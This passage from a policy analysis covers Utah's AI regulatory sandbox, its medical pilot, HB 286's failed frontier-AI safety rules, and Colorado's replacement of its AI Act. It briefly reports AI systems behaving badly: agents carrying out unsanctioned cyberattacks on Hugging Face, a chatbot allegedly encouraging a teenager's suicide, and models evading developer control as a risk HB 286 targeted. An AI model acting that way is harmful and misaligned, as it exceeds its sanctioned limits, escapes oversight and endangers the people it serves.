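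The *Frequently Asked Questions* give no user numbers, error rates or complaint totals for any of the seven companies, and mention no terminations. This is a weakness in a program that the office says is mainly meant to gather evidence. The office says it audits key figures and reports to the legislature each year.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on December 1, which would have required an extension.

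### Changes to the AI Policy Act

The legislature narrowed the act's disclosure rules in 2025 with SB 226. A customer must now clearly ask whether they are dealing with AI before a business has to answer. Licensed professionals must disclose their use of AI without being asked only in high-risk interactions, where the AI collects sensitive personal information and gives advice that someone might rely on for an important decision, such as a medical or legal one. The law also created a safe harbor from these rules for businesses whose AI identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it.

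HB 320 (Utah Legislature, 2026) took effect on May 6, 2026, and added joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how an existing state law or rule applies to an AI product. A clinic unsure whether a records rule covers its note-taking software, for example, could seek a written answer instead of an exemption. The bill also let courts, public schools and universities, and local governments join agreements alongside state agencies.

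According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a company can now ask for two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a test can last three years. The provisions are due to expire on July 1, 2027. Unless legislators act sooner, they will have to decide whether to renew them in their early 2027 session, when the pilots announced in October will be a few months old.

### Deepfakes and AI companions

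In a 2025 study, the office examined how people can tell whether an image, recording or document is authentic. It compared methods such as watermarks and content credentials, some of which don't survive a screenshot, and warned that requiring the wrong method could give people a false sense of security.

The office says its findings helped inform HB 276, which became law in 2026. It requires digital provenance information that helps viewers tell whether a picture or video came from a camera or from AI. It also gives people a way to act against someone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent. The study's influence is easier to see in the provenance requirement, because nonconsensual intimate images do harm whether or not viewers believe they are real.

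The lab's part in HB 438, the 2026 bill on AI companions, is harder to trace. Busse said in 2025 that her team was working on the subject, but the published learning agenda has no separate entry for it. The agenda's current topics are health care, liability, and AI agents that act on a person's behalf. The office's list of recent laws it supported includes HB 276 but not HB 438.

### Relief for one company at a time

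The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) largely praised the program but criticized its reliance on agreements with individual companies. The think tank warned that these agreements risk preferential treatment and scale poorly because each waiver takes a good deal of paperwork. It considered them reasonable for early pilots but wanted Utah to tie waivers to performance benchmarks instead of particular companies once data came in.

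Utah has partly addressed the concern about favoritism. The office publishes the signed agreements, and outside clinicians review proposals. Boyd and Steinagel also told the medical board that the state does not promote any private company. But the Utah Department of Commerce had announced the Doctronic pilot in January as a "Groundbreaking Partnership", which sounds like promotion. The safeguards also make the other problem worse, because several rounds of review and revision take time for every applicant.

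The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) defended the agreements because they settle in advance who is responsible. It argued that without an agreement, a pharmacist who filled an AI-authorized renewal could be breaking rules that assume a physician approved it. This is an advantage over leaving the law unclear, though a general rule could give every pharmacist the same protection at once.

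On November 24, 2026, the office moved toward general rules by publishing draft legislation on clinical AI, which it prepared with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would require hospitals to document each AI tool they use, including which patients it serves and who must review its output. Software that only drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis would not need a regulatory mitigation agreement if a licensed clinician made the decision.

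AI that acts before a clinician has properly reviewed its output would still need an agreement, so companies with the most autonomous products would have to negotiate with the state one at a time. Checking a sample, or checking after the output has reached the patient, would not count as proper review, and Doctronic's later phases rely on those methods. Whoever controlled such a system could be sued for malpractice like any other health care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability.

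## How legislators and companies responded, and how Colorado changed course

No Utah legislator voted against the AI Policy Act in 2024, and a national network of conservative legislators soon recommended it to other states. That unity ended in 2026 over a bill to impose safety duties on the largest AI developers. Colorado's act had weaker support, and the state's governor promised changes a month after signing it.

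### The vote and the model bill

The Senate passed Utah's bill 26–0 and the House 73–0, with three senators and two representatives absent or not voting, according to the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). Cox and Busse have called the vote unanimous, which is true of those who voted. The bill was easy to support because it required little of ordinary businesses and authorized the new office for only a year.

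The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators, wrote a model bill based on Utah's law. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* repeats Utah's five conditions for regulatory mitigation and its 12-month limit almost word for word. But it leaves out Utah's disclosure rules, so a state that adopted it would get the AI office and the regulatory relief without the consumer protections. It also puts the office under the attorney general and lets it look for gaps in the law only where existing rules fail to address "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable harm". Busse's proposals on mental health chatbots, which relied on surveys and consultation, might not all have met that standard.

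ALEC (2024) praised Utah for easing regulation "instead of attempting to regulate 'algorithmic bias'", an obvious reference to laws like Colorado's. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) still recommends the model act, along with a separate bill stating that illegal discrimination remains illegal whatever technology a company uses. ALEC thus openly makes the argument about discrimination that Busse has left to others.

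### How many states copied Utah

In June 2025, Busse said that many states had copied Utah's legislation. If she meant the learning laboratory, she was exaggerating. *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, a review by the Georgetown University research project ETO, lists only Utah, Delaware and Texas as states that have adopted AI sandboxes.

Delaware's measure directed officials to help draft sandbox legislation, not to run a program, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*. In 2026, Connecticut similarly ordered a state commissioner to plan a sandbox, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The law combined the sandbox plan with regulation, imposing new duties on companies that offer companion chatbots or use automated hiring tools. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) listed Oklahoma's sandbox as only a proposal.

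Texas is the best example of a state imitating Utah, though it seems to have taken the idea more than the text. Its governor signed a sandbox law in June 2025, the month Busse spoke, and the program took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, the bill was originally closer to Colorado's act and would have gone further by letting individuals sue. Legislators cut most of the duties before passing it. Texas lets a company test a product for three years, compared with Utah's original one year, and requires quarterly reports on performance and consumer feedback.

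Busse may have been counting bills that other states were considering, or laws that resemble Utah's rules on disclosure.

### Legislators against the moratorium

In June 2025, Utah's House leaders and 62 of its 104 state senators and representatives wrote to the state's congressional delegation to oppose the federal moratorium. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, drafted the letter. He argued that a moratorium would also hurt responsible businesses by leaving their competitors free to act unethically, KSL reported.

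Cullimore signed the letter but accepted part of the moratorium's purpose. He said its supporters wanted to stop "foundational regulations", meaning rules that restrict the kind of technology AI companies can develop. He said Utah's laws did not do that, but the moratorium was so broad that it would have covered them anyway. He thought it would be appropriate for Congress to attach conditions only to foundational regulation.

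This distinction is useful, but Colorado's act does not clearly fall on the wrong side of it. The act mostly required documentation and assessments, so a moratorium limited to foundational regulation might have left much of it intact.

Congress left the moratorium out of the budget law. Later in 2025, twelve Republican legislators from Utah signed a letter against a similar provision in the annual defense bill, according to KPCW (2025). In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His order named only one state, Colorado.

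### Proposals for a federal sandbox

In April 2026 Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, proposed a national version of the state's program. The idea came out of an April 2 meeting between Utah's congressional delegation and state leaders, including Cox and Cullimore. Trump had asked Congress in March to replace most state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". That plan had stalled, partly because it offered consumers little protection. Kennedy thought Utah's program could help revive the plan by giving companies certainty while also recommending consumer protections. Deseret News (2026) quoted him as saying the administration "might just lift the template that already is working".

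Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had already introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy temporarily waive regulations it considered outdated, so that developers could launch new products. Chris Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a Utah policy group, told Deseret News that this was "definitely a Utah model".

A federal sandbox would resemble Utah's program in offering waivers, but Utah's office also studies AI and proposes new laws, and those tasks matter at least as much to Busse's argument. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, saw a federal sandbox as a possible compromise between the states and the administration, but warned against replacing state laws with something much weaker. A program that only waived rules would do little to address his concern.

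### What companies supported

Cox said in June 2025 that AI companies "actually support what we're doing", though KSL did not report him naming any. Some evidence for this comes from companies that want to use the program. Cullimore said the Doctronic agreement had attracted an influx of businesses, which wanted the federal government to adopt the same model. The founder of an AI company wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the company was based in Utah because of the state's approach. These companies stand to benefit from regulatory relief, and Cullimore, who relayed the businesses' views, sponsored the law that provides it.

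Industry representatives were much less friendly to HB 438, the 2026 bill on AI companions, which would have penalized companies whose chatbots held harmful conversations with minors. Deseret News described their opposition as overwhelming. The bill passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Cox's claim is therefore believable for the learning laboratory, but not for everything Utah has tried to do about AI.

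Free-market policy institutes held similar views. The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote favorably of ALEC's version of the learning laboratory in *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*. Koopman liked the sandbox and saw the failure of Utah's two main AI bills in 2026 as a sign that legislators were balancing public policy with a dynamic economy. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, opposed one of those bills, HB 286, according to a tracker in WritingPartners' *Full Summaries Sorted* (2026).

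Busse's argument that AI needs public trust also has some support from business. Shawn Miele, whose Utah company MyAdvice builds AI systems for doctors, dentists and lawyers, told KSL that some potential clients "absolutely do not trust AI yet", though he did not endorse a particular law.

### HB 286 and the White House

Fiefia's HB 286 would have imposed binding rules in Utah on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

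Most of the duties fell on a "large frontier developer", a company that had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had annual revenue of at least $500 million. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required such a company to:

- publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control, where the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
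- publish and follow a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents to the Office of AI Policy within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models.

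The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill let companies choose their own safety measures but required them to explain how they used outside evaluators and recognized standards.

HB 286 would have made the Office of AI Policy less dependent on companies that volunteer. It would have required the largest developers to report incidents to the office, and required the office to recommend changes to the law every year.

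A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, 2026, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and a director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, joined Fiefia to present it (Utah Legislature, 2026). A survey released with the bill found that 90% of Utah voters wanted AI developers to have safety protocols for children (TechBuzz News, 2026). Supporting that goal isn't the same as supporting the bill's reporting rules and fines.

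White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) cited a source who said the officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) said in a single sentence that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and gave no legal argument. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but didn't explain them.

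The House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and it never got a final vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* says the memo came a few days earlier, but the WritingPartners tracker, dated February 10, already listed the bill as circled. If the tracker is right, the memo can't have caused the initial delay, although the White House's private lobbying could have. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported AI safety legislation, blamed the bill's failure on the memo, which she said had created confusion and conflicting opinions. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill. Fiefia planned to keep working on it between sessions.

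Published accounts of the dispute do not report a position from Busse or the Department of Commerce, even though the bill would have given her office substantial new duties. Cox objected to the federal pressure without quite endorsing the bill. KUER reported that on February 19 he said "regulation should be left to the states", but he distinguished building a model in competition with China from selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He was claiming the second subject for Utah, while HB 286 covered both.

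### Cox's proposals of September 2026

By September, Cox wanted many of the same protections from Congress. In an open letter on September 14, he called for mandatory reports of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the most advanced models. He also wanted to block sales of necessary components to China. AI agents' unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had alarmed him, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He said he was not asking for a moratorium on AI development.

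Trump took the opposite view, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Trump also called concerns about AI a "HOAX".

Cox's letter is consistent with Cullimore's distinction, since it leaves the development of frontier models to a national framework and the uses of AI largely to the states. It fits less well with the idea of studying a technology before regulating it, because Cox wanted binding rules on frontier models without a trial in the learning laboratory. The laboratory would have been a poor place to test those rules, since a state can't learn much about rare catastrophes from a small pilot, such as one in which an AI system renews 250 prescriptions.

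### Colorado's two-year retreat

Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024 while warning that it created a "complex compliance regime". A month later, he and Weiser, the attorney general, promised in a letter to overhaul the act, citing companies' complaints. Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver technology company Ibotta, was among the critics. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, defended it but agreed to explore changes, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight*.

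Some companies supported the act. Evi Fuelle of Credo AI urged other states to follow Colorado, citing the risks of social media that had gone unaddressed. Credo AI sells AI governance software, so it stood to gain from laws that required more governance. A year later, Cox and Busse used the same history of social media to support Utah's approach.

Legislators failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but the legislature could agree only to delay the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis had supported the federal moratorium, which would have blocked his own state's law, while Weiser opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

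In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case. Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement, and the court's order extended the pause to any replacement the legislature passed that session. The pause was to last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) therefore warned that the suit could delay the new law too.

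The legislature passed SB 26-189 by a large majority, and Polis signed it on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

### What SB 26-189 dropped and kept

The new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. It dropped most of the internal procedures that the 2024 act required and kept most of the rights of the people affected.

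| Requirement | Colorado AI Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management program and impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Telling consumers they are interacting with AI | Yes | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for its customers | Yes | Kept, in simpler form |
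| Notice before using the system on someone | Yes | Kept, with less detail |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Yes | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavorable decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

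Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time. He told CBS News that he had never meant to hurt AI (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). He brought more of the affected groups into the negotiations for the second law.

The privacy group EPIC objected that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements. It also criticized the legislature for exempting many industries likely to use automated decisions and for not letting individuals sue. The 2024 act had not let them sue either, so the bigger loss is the testing. An applicant can ask for an explanation of one rejection, but only someone who examines the results for many applicants is likely to find that a system disfavors older people.

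The law firm Goodwin thinks companies may test their systems anyway. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, SB 26-189 divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, and they can't use a contract to shift it, so each would want evidence that it had been careful. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also argues that the new law is broader in some ways. It now covers an AI output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, which is probably an easier test to meet than the old "substantial factor" standard. The legislature also removed an exemption for banks and narrowed the one for health care.

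### How far Colorado's retreat supports Busse

Colorado's experience fits Busse's warning about overly broad laws. The governor called the act complex before it took effect, the attorney general thought it required impact assessments from the wrong companies, and its sponsor later called it aggressive. More study beforehand might have revealed these problems and spared the state two years of uncertainty.

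Supporters of the act could answer that passing it made companies negotiate. The groups that bargained over SB 26-189 knew that a stricter law would take effect if they failed to agree, and a voluntary program creates no such pressure. Colorado also ended up with a narrower law after long consultation, roughly the result Busse wants, though it passed the stricter law first.

The repeal is weak evidence that the old duties would have kept useful products from the public, because the act never took effect. The repeal followed pressure from companies, the White House and a federal lawsuit, and Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) found that many other state AI laws had also been changed or delayed as their deadlines approached. HB 286 failed under that kind of pressure too, although it applied to only a handful of developers, and its defeat is likewise weak evidence of how well it would have worked.

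Even the narrower Colorado law regulates decisions that Utah's program does not. Under SB 26-189, the retailer whose software scores résumés would no longer need a risk management program or an annual assessment in Colorado. It would still have to notify applicants about the software, explain the software's role to those it rejected, and let them correct their data and ask for a human review where commercially reasonable. Utah's AI Policy Act gives rejected applicants none of these rights.
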